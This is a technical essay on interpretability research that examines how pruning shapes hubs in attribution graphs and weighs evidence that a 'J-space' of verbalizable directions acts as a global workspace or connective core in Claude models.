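A graph with six nodes shows what pruning does to hubs. A and B are tokens in the prompt, C, D and E are features, and F is the output token. C gets half its input from each token and has edges to D, E and F. D gets 47.5% of its input from each token and 5% from C. E gets all its input from C. F gets 75% of its input from D, 15% from E and 10% from C.

C influences F directly (0.10), through E (0.15) and through D (0.05 × 0.75 = 0.04), for a total of 0.29. The table lists every node's influence, along with its degree and betweenness before and after pruning. A node's betweenness here is the number of pairs of nodes whose shortest path runs through it, with a tie counting as half.

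| Node | Influence on F | Degree before | Betweenness before | Degree after | Betweenness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.29 | 5 | 3 | removed | removed |
| D | 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 0.15 | 2 | 0 | removed | removed |
| F | output | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nodes A, B and D have 80% of the total influence, so the first step removes C and E. The second step keeps all three remaining edges.

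Before pruning, C is the hub on both measures. It receives information from both tokens and sends it to every later node, much as a connective core would. After pruning, D is the hub, and its betweenness has doubled because the competing routes through C are gone.

Pruning keeps only the nodes that lead to the answer. Routes converge as they approach the output, so features just before it tend to gain centrality. Features that influence many others tend to disappear unless that influence affects the token being predicted. The pruned graph also omits links that matter only for a later word or a different question.

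### Split features and missing links

Whether a feature is a hub can also depend on how finely the transcoder divides the model's activity. Larger transcoders often split a general feature into several specific ones. Suppose three features replace D in the example, and each contributes a third of what D did. Each has an influence of 0.25, less than C's 0.29, so C now survives pruning. In the unpruned graph, C's degree rises from 5 to 7 and each token's degree rises from 2 to 4, even though the model computes the same thing.

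Ameisen and colleagues group similar features into supernodes by hand. In one graph, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts and have positive edges to the same later nodes, so they treat the three as one node. Anyone counting edges has to decide on the grouping first, because it determines each node's degree.

The type of transcoder also affects path lengths. If each layer has its own transcoder, a concept that persists through the model can appear as a chain of nearly identical features. For a prompt about Copenhagen, one such chain had seven steps, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced it to features in the first layer. The average path from the prompt to the output was 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. The small-world index would therefore probably differ between the two graphs of this prompt.

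Some links are missing from the graph altogether, because error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. If the features fail to capture a component that passes information from one part of the model to another, an error node takes its place and has a betweenness of zero. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled text. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

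Fixing the attention patterns also hides the links that determine where heads attend. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", an attention head can find "Sally" because it follows the earlier "Aunt". The attribution graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally", but it doesn't show why the head attended there. For the same reason, it would omit the link in GPT-2 Small through which a previous-token head supplies keys to induction heads. A core that worked by directing other heads' attention could be essential to the model and still have few edges. By default, the graph also omits features that other features have switched off, because it includes only active ones.

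### Circuits of whole heads and MLPs

Some researchers build graphs for a task from the model's own heads and MLPs, so they don't need a transcoder. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) give each head separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, so their graphs include the links through attention patterns that Ameisen and colleagues' graphs leave out.

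The importance of an edge depends on a comparison between two prompts, such as the same sentence with different names. Researchers replace what the edge carries on the original prompt, $e$, with what it carries on the altered one, $\tilde e$, and measure the change in the loss $L$. Doing this separately for every edge is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates all the changes together from the gradient of the loss:

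$$|\Delta L| \approx \left| (e - \tilde e)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e} \right| .$$

Bhaskar and colleagues instead learn which edges to keep. Their method, edge pruning, gives the edge from component $j$ to component $i$ a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, so that component $i$ receives

$$\sum_j \left[ z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde y_j \right],$$

where $y_j$ is component $j$'s output on the original prompt and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the altered one. Training adjusts the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while removing a target share of edges. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1.

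Attribution patching and edge pruning can keep different components. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) compared them on GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. Both methods removed about 94% of the edges. Attribution patching took 4 seconds and scored 0.70 for accuracy against the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Edge pruning took 49 minutes and scored 0.77. At high sparsity, attribution patching lost some of the heads that stop the model from choosing the wrong name, because these heads work together and each has a low score on its own. It could remove a core for the same reason if the core's components work together.

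Both methods also favour components that distinguish between the two prompts. A head that signals that the sentence is about a gift may send the same signal whichever names appear. Then $e - \tilde e$ is zero, and removing the edge has no effect. Both methods can therefore easily remove the general-purpose communication one would expect from a core. Bhaskar and colleagues also give each node a mask that can remove all its outgoing edges at once. This speeds up training, but it could help create hubs by concentrating the remaining edges on a few nodes.

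Components that appear in several circuits would be better candidates for a core. Bhaskar and colleagues found two circuits in CodeLlama-13B that evaluate logical expressions, one from instructions and the other from worked examples. Each contained about 1,550 of the model's 3.88 million edges (0.04%) and matched the full model's performance. The larger circuit included 62.7% of the smaller one's edges. This overlap is large for such sparse graphs, but both circuits solve the same kind of problem, so the shared edges could be specific to logic.

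### Weights that do not depend on the prompt

A feature that is a hub on one prompt may be inactive on another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", looked for a feature that was active on all of them, and found none. Graphs of different tasks could overlap even less.

The transcoder also provides links that are the same for every prompt. The virtual weight between two features adds up what the earlier one writes before the later one's layer and compares it with what the later one reads:

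$$V_{st} = \left\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{\text{enc},t} \right\rangle .$$

In principle, these weights could give a wiring diagram of the whole replacement model. But the graph would again be almost complete, because nearly any two vectors in a shared stream have a nonzero dot product. Ten million features spread evenly over 17 layers form about 47 trillion cross-layer pairs.

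Applying a threshold doesn't remove all the interference, because some of the largest weights also seem to be interference. Ameisen and colleagues examined all the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. Such a connection probably doesn't affect what the model does with ordinary text.

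They therefore multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st} .$$

Many more of the strongest connections then make sense to a human. However, the adjustment can create hubs of its own. If a feature is always active at a level of 1, the factor is 1 for every target. If another feature is active at that level on one token in a thousand, independently of the target, the factor is 0.001. With equal virtual weights, the first feature's edges are 1,000 times as strong, even though it might supply only a constant, as massive activations do. Ameisen and colleagues also found that the adjustment turned some very small virtual weights into strong connections, which suggests that the result depends heavily on which features are active together. The adjusted weights also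 leave out links through attention heads.

Limiting the graph to one kind of task reduces the interference. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 problems, which left 2,931 in the 18-layer model. Most of the connections between them made sense. For example, features for individual numbers fed features for combinations such as "6 + 9", which fed features for sums ending in 5. Such a graph describes the model's addition well, but it can't show which features also connect other abilities.

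### How many graphs researchers can compare

Researchers can now make and label enough attribution graphs to look for features shared between tasks. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that computing one graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model it covers and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. Annotating a graph by hand takes one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated this step by having GPT-5 mini describe the features and group them into supernodes. Answering a question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires identifying the state first, and the pipeline found a supernode for this intermediate step in 97 of 100 graphs.

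Patel and colleagues also annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, keeping only the 40 to 80 most influential nodes in each. At about 5 cents per graph, 1,000 graphs cost about $50. Denser graphs with about 585 features cost 60 cents each, or $600 for 1,000, still far less than 1,000 to 2,000 hours of manual work would cost.

But a method designed to make graphs readable may discard the nodes that a core would need. Patel and colleagues told the language model to avoid supernodes for uninformative patterns such as punctuation and to drop irrelevant ones. A feature that supports many tasks could easily seem irrelevant to each of them. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses MLP neurons as nodes. These do not depend on a transcoder, so they are easier to match between graphs. *ADAG* keeps a neuron only if its estimated contribution exceeds 0.5% of the combined score of the top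 five output tokens, and it compares two neurons only on prompts where both passed this cut-off. That works for finding neurons with similar roles, but a search for a core would also have to consider the prompts where a neuron is absent.

Graphs can be measured on an even larger scale without labelling them. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) labelled about 290,000 reasoning steps by Llama 3.1 8B as correct or incorrect, then used measures of the steps' attribution graphs, including degree and betweenness, to predict the errors. On arithmetic, the full set of measures scored 92.5, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Leaving out density, centrality and path lengths reduced the score only to 90.9, while leaving out the nodes' influence and activity reduced it to 88.3. On word problems, a classifier trained on arithmetic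 scored 57, while one trained on word problems scored 70. The graph patterns that accompany errors therefore seem to differ between tasks, although the graphs could still share a core that is unrelated to errors.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three sets of questions about retrieved documents. They measured how much a single node dominated each graph by taking the highest PageRank, a centrality score that adds up to 1 over all nodes. Correct answers had lower values, which may mean that hubs are a bad sign, though graph size could explain part of the difference because the average PageRank is 0.02 in a graph with 50 nodes and 0.01 in one with 100. They also merged features by token, so a hub in their graphs is a word in the text rather than a part of the model.

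### What a core would have to pass

To claim that a model has a connective core, researchers would need graphs from many tasks, such as arithmetic, translation, factual questions and writing code. The graphs should trace several output tokens per text, because a node like C may matter for only some of them. The researchers would also have to fix the feature groups in advance and count how often each group appears, including on prompts where it is active but pruned.

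They would then need a null model that goes through the same pruning. One option is to shuffle the weights of each node's incoming edges among sources in the same layer, then recalculate influence and prune again. This preserves the layer order and how concentrated each node's input is. Features near the output would tend to be central in the shuffled graphs too, so their position alone would not make them part of a core.

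The null model must also account for how often a feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 60% of prompts and survives pruning in 10% of the shuffled graphs where it is active. It would appear in about 60 of 1,000 graphs by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.5 if the prompts are independent. If it appeared in 200, that would be strong evidence that many tasks use it, but not that it connects other features.

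Influence scores are not enough to show which features control a model's answer, so interventions are needed. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer "Austin" to questions about the capitals of 49 other states by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying features for Texas. Intervening on their automatically labelled groups of features worked for 40 states, and using groups labelled by people worked for 38. Features chosen only by their influence worked for at most six states, even though they had more combined influence than the labelled ones, and random features worked for none.

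A test for a core could use the same controls but measure communication between features instead of the answer. Researchers would hold the candidate core at its original activity and check whether an earlier feature's effect on later ones shrinks, as with the hubs of a correlation graph. They would compare the result with what happens when they hold equally influential features from the same layers. Attention patterns should be free to change, as they were in Birardi and Paulo's experiments, so that the test includes routes that the attribution graph leaves out. The same features would have to pass the test on tasks that have little else in common.

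## How widely the J-space is read and written

A connective core in a transformer could be a set of heads or neurons, or a set of directions in the residual stream that many components write to and many others read from. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes such a set of directions in Anthropic's Claude models and calls it the J-space. The paper compares the J-space with the workspace in global workspace theory, the theory behind Shanahan's connective core. Most of the results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

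### A direction for every word

The Jacobian lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream at each layer. A small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ alters the stream at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this effect to a first approximation. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

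$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial x_j^{L}}{\partial x_i^{\ell}} \text{ over prompts and positions } i \le j, \qquad v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w .$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, $L$ is the final layer, $u_w$ is the vector that turns the final stream into a score for token $w$, and $v_w$ is that token's J-lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that, to a first approximation, adding a small amount of $v_w$ raises the score of $w$ more, on average, than adding the same amount of any other direction. Averaging over prompts separates words the model is generally ready to say from words that matter in only one context.

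The J-space is the set of points reachable by adding positive amounts of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. It is not a smaller subspace, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors together span the whole stream. About 25 of them are active at a typical token, and they explain less than 10% of the variance in the model's activity.

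Meaningful words appear in the lens about a third of the way through the model. In the last few layers, the token the model is about to produce replaces them. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers in between the workspace layers. When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", these layers contain "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

### Counting readers and writers

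Gurnee and colleagues test how many MLP neurons read from or write to a direction by computing the cosine between the direction and each neuron's weight vector. They use the next layer's input weights for reading and the previous layer's output weights for writing.

Nearly all of these cosines differ from zero, so Gurnee and colleagues set a cut-off $\tau$ at the 99.9th percentile of the absolute cosines for random directions. They add up the squared cosines above the cut-off and divide by the same sum for random directions:

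$$T(v) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,|\cos(w_i,v)|>\tau} \cos^2(w_i, v)}{\text{the same sum for random directions}} .$$

The paper calls this score tail energy, and random directions score 1. It reports the median score over 500 directions of each type. The comparison directions are the weights of MLP neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a large dictionary of features. The paper groups the autoencoder features by how closely each aligns with a few J-lens vectors.

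The J-lens vectors score well above 1 for both reading and writing in the workspace layers, while the neurons' directions stay near 1. Features score higher the more closely they align with the J-space. Reading is strongest in the early workspace layers and writing in the later ones. According to Anthropic's research summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), far more components read and write J-space patterns than ordinary patterns, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network.

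These measurements describe a graph with two types of node, directions and neurons. Without a cut-off, every direction has an edge to every neuron, so all directions have the same degree. With the cut-off, a random direction keeps 0.1% of its edges on average, or 40 in a layer of 40,000 neurons. The architecture does not determine which directions keep more, so degree becomes informative. The edges are cosines, so rescaling a neuron's weights or rotating the residual stream does not change the graph.

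However, tail energy depends on how strongly neurons align with a direction as well as how many do. Suppose the stream has 10,000 dimensions and the layer has 40,000 neurons. A direction with 4,000 edges of typical strength has a tail energy of about 100, and so does a direction with the usual 40 edges and five more neurons that align with it perfectly. If Anthropic's factor of a hundred refers to tail energy, it need not mean a hundred times as many readers or writers. The number of edges per direction would show whether it does.

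Gurnee and colleagues also assign each neuron to the direction it matches best. The candidates are either six groups of 2,000 features, ordered from most to least aligned with the J-space, or equal numbers of J-lens vectors and neuron directions. They also pass a direction through the next layer's MLP and measure the output's length relative to that for random directions, a ratio they call gain.

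| Measurement | J-space directions | Comparison directions | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons reading from the most and least aligned features, at the peak | 42% | 6% | 17% |
| Best match is a J-lens vector or a neuron direction, workspace layers | 60–65% | 35–40% | 50% |
| The same, before the workspace layers | About 15% | About 85% | 50% |
| Gain of J-lens vectors and neuron directions, workspace layers | Up to about 10 | About 1 | 1 |

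These differences are clear but much smaller than a hundredfold. In a layer of 40,000 neurons, 42% would mean an average of 8.4 readers for each of the most aligned features, compared with 1.2 for the least aligned and 3.3 by chance. These averages don't show whether a few features have most of the readers.

The measure for attention heads is even less like a degree. It measures how unevenly the heads carry a direction, so a direction that only one head carries scores higher than one that all heads carry equally. J-lens vectors score high on the weights that determine what heads copy and write, and less high on those that determine where heads attend. This suggests that some heads specialise in relaying J-space content, but it doesn't show that many heads read it.

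### What the definition builds in

The lens selects directions for their effect on later output, so a J-lens vector must have some readers. Suppose that only one MLP layer lies between layer $\ell$ and the output. Leaving out normalisation, the J-lens vector is then

$$v_w = u_w + \sum_i c_i\, w_i^{\text{in}}, \qquad c_i = g_i\,(w_i^{\text{out}} \cdot u_w),$$

where $w_i^{\text{in}}$ and $w_i^{\text{out}}$ are neuron $i$'s input and output weights and $g_i$ is the average slope of its activation function. The vector therefore contains the input weights of the neurons that promote or suppress the word. These are the same weights that the reading test compares it with.

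The effect can be large. In a stream of 10,000 dimensions, the cut-off is a cosine of about 0.033. If $u_w$ and the input weights have length 1 and are otherwise unrelated, and 100 neurons each have $c_i = 0.1$, then the cosine between $v_w$ and each neuron's input weights is $0.1/\sqrt{2} = 0.071$, more than twice the cut-off. The direction gains about 100 readers on top of the usual 40 only because of how the lens defines it.

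The formula contains only layers after $\ell$, so wide writing does not follow from it in this way. But some of it has another explanation. Training teaches late neurons to promote the next token, and late J-lens vectors are close to the vectors that score tokens. Writing is strongest in the later workspace layers, where, as Gurnee and colleagues note, the model is preparing its output. Wide writing in the earlier workspace layers would be better evidence of a shared channel.

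Two comparisons suggest that the definition does not fully explain why the J-space is read so widely. The same formula defines J-lens vectors in the early layers, where their gain is only about 1, although the lens may work poorly there. In the early workspace layers, the most aligned autoencoder features have a higher gain than the J-lens vectors, even though the autoencoder learns its features by reconstructing activity, without using their effects on output. The lens was used to select these features, but if the definition were the whole explanation, one would expect the J-lens vectors to have the higher gain.

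For attention heads, Gurnee and colleagues also applied a single random rotation to all the J-lens vectors, which keeps the angles between them but breaks their relationship to the model's weights. They looked for heads that amplify a set of directions and copy them without mixing them. The best heads for the real vectors clearly outperformed the best heads for the rotated ones, so the geometry of the vectors alone cannot explain the result.

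Many words may also share readers. The J-lens vectors occupy fewer dimensions in the early workspace layers, where reading is strongest, than in the later ones. If thousands of words share a few dimensions, a neuron that reads one of those dimensions could count as a reader of all those words. Removing the shared dimensions before counting would show how many neurons read each word separately.

A stricter null model would replace $u_w$ with a random vector and apply the same averaged Jacobian. The resulting directions would keep the advantage that J-lens vectors get from their definition, but would have no connection to any word. If they had as many readers as those vectors, wide reading would be a general property of directions that affect later layers.

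### One swap, several answers

Interventions provide the better evidence for broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prompts about the capital, language and continent of France. They swapped the amounts of activity along the J-lens vectors for "France" and "China" and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The same swap changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic reports that it also changed the answer about currency to the yuan.

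The result is less consistent for other concepts. Gurnee and colleagues tried four questions each about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps per question. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. Swaps worked best when the original concept was strongly present in the lens. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that do not match their tokens.

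Another experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of a concept's representation. It used 90 questions that depend on an unspoken intermediate concept, such as the spider in the question about legs. The researchers found a direction for each concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder.

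They then swapped the remainder again while holding the concept's J-space activity at its original level. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect seems to pass through the J-space. The experiments that zeroed hubs in correlation graphs did not include a test like this.

To find out which abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activity along the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. Doing this over a wide band of layers barely affected performance on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar or the extraction of answers from a passage. Performance on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero. On translation, summarisation, analogies and sonnet writing, the model did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance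 on mathematics problems dropped less when the model wrote out its reasoning.

The model can also use the same fact with or without the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model worked on a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

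These removals show which tasks depend on the J-space, but they are weaker evidence that it links other parts of the model. The best control removes equally active directions outside the J-space, because removing random directions usually takes away much less activity than removing the ten most active J-lens vectors. In a related experiment on how models describe experience, Gurnee and colleagues matched the size of the changes, and the controls had little effect.

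They also disabled the 1% of workspace-layer heads that best relay J-lens vectors. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words in the lens remained, compared with 86% after disabling random heads from the same layers. In another test, they added a word's J-lens vector while the model read a question, and they asked the model to name the injected thought. Disabling the relay heads cut the success rate from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not lower it. Disabling the relay heads changed the model's next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads, so the relay heads seem to matter mainly for moving J-space content between tokens.

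### A workspace without loops

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, commented on the finding at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They call it a landmark in consciousness research and see the wide reading and writing as resembling the long-range connections they expect of workspace neurons. But they point out that their theory predicts neurons with a particular shape and location. The J-space has no neurons of its own, since it consists of directions in the activity of units that also carry other information.

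A larger difference is that a transformer has no loops within a single pass. In the brain, signals travel back and forth between regions, which can keep a thought active. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that depth could partly play the role of time, since each layer can build on the result of the one before. Gurnee and colleagues likewise say that the broadcast they found takes place across the model's layers, without recurrent connections.

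They also found no clearly separate processors for the workspace to connect, whereas Shanahan's core links processes that would otherwise have little contact. If any component can already read any earlier component's output from the residual stream, a shared set of directions may give components a common format rather than a connection they lacked.

There is some evidence that the workspace has the limited capacity that makes Shanahan's coalitions compete. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six were in the lens at a time, and one or two in any single layer. When the list changed from animals to colours, the colours quickly displaced the animals. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for evidence that content enters the workspace all or nothing. In response, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model mixtures of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture,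 while the workspace layers mostly settled on one country.

The lens is also only an approximation. It covers only single-token concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues identified the end of the workspace layers partly after seeing the results. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, thinks the lens reveals something significant but warns that it is easy to read too much into such after-the-fact analysis. Nanda's review was also invited, and according to Anthropic it includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model. However, axrlab's *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* reports that the writer Erik Hoel ran Anthropic's code on open-weight models and found no clear division into early, workspace and output layers.

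### A test of what the receiver computes

A model may need a channel that only forwards finished answers. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, November 2026) proposed four tests of what the parts of a model do with a shared channel. The tests check whether the model needs the channel, whether the receivers combine the message with their own knowledge, how the message changes what they retrieve, and whether one message can serve several receivers.

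The second test uses two texts. In the original, Jeff is carrying a football in the room, and Bill is at the hospital. In the other text, the person carrying the football is Bill, who is now in the kitchen. One module represents who has each object, and another represents where each person is. The researchers ask where the football is in the original text, but replace the first module's message with its message from the other text.

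| Answer | What the second module did |
|---|---|
| Room | Ignored the new message |
| Kitchen | Forwarded an answer that the message already contained |
| Hospital | Took Bill's name from the message and looked up Bill's location |

He and Wu tried this on small language models whose modules can communicate only through a learned workspace. The models gave the combined answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases. Two further models differed only in their training data. Both answered correctly with the workspace and failed without it, so removing it could not have distinguished them. However, one forwarded answers in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined information in all 512.

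A model can also have a broadcast channel and hardly use it. In one design, a single module could read all the facts. Switching off the broadcast left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, and replacing its content changed none of them. A model can also use a channel that it could do without, so switching the channel off may not reveal that use. When two models had a second route between modules, they lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers with the workspace switched off, but replacing a message changed 76 and 134 answers to the combined answer.

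He and Wu also ran a version of the test on the pretrained transformer Qwen2.5-1.5B. Replacing its representation of a name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. They suggest targeting workspace-like representations in large models next.

The swap from France to China resembles their second test. The same change gave different answers to different questions, which suggests that later components supplied the facts. Alternatively, the J-lens vector for "China" could contain traces of "Beijing" and "yuan", with the question selecting between them. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this in their questions with an intermediate step. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, so the concept was probably not just carrying the answer.

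A direct test would insert the J-space activity from a prompt about China's currency into a prompt about France's capital. The model would answer "Paris" if later components ignored the inserted activity, "yuan" if they passed on an answer from the first prompt, and "Beijing" if they combined the activity with the new question. The J-space swaps test one question at a time, whereas He and Wu tested several receivers at once. They trained models in which one message reached three modules with different knowledge. All three modules gave the right combined answer in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the new message.

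### The J-space as a connective core

The J-space comes closer to meeting the broadcast requirement for a connective core than the other three requirements. Many neurons read and write its directions, and the country swaps show that different questions can draw on the same representation. The results for animals and numbers are weaker, so it is unclear how far this extends.

The evidence for dependence is also good but less complete. Holding J-space activity fixed blocked most of the effect of other activity on the model's answers, which comes close to testing communication. Researchers would still need to compare this with holding equally active directions outside the J-space fixed, and to measure effects between specific components as well as on the final answer.

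Centrality is harder to judge. A direction with 40 writers and 40 readers offers a route between 1,600 pairs of neurons, and one with 400 of each offers 160,000. But these pairs may have other routes, because a later neuron can read an earlier one's output along directions outside the J-space. The graph contains only the directions researchers chose to include, and omitting those other routes would inflate betweenness. Reading and writing also peak at different depths, so a direction with many readers in one layer may not have many writers there.

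The read and write counts cannot be used to test density within the core. Every edge joins a direction to a neuron, so a set of directions has no internal edges and its knotty-centrality is 0. Adding neurons to the set would allow internal edges, but the density could not be much above one half, because no edge joins two directions or two neurons.

Testing how densely the directions are linked would require a different graph, in which an edge measures how much activity along one word's direction changes activity along another's in a later layer. Gurnee and colleagues built attribution graphs of this kind for single prompts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the node for 21 fed into the node for 42, which fed into the node for 49. However, most of the influence on the output in these graphs passed through activity outside the J-space. Averaging such graphs over many tasks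 would show whether the J-space's directions are densely linked or mostly act through the rest of the model.

The heads that relay J-space content could also be part of a core, and like the brain regions in Shanahan's proposal, they are fixed components. Disabling them disrupts reports of injected thoughts, but Gurnee and colleagues do not report how strongly the heads influence one another. Most of them are in the first half of the workspace layers, so some pairs may share a layer and therefore cannot be linked.
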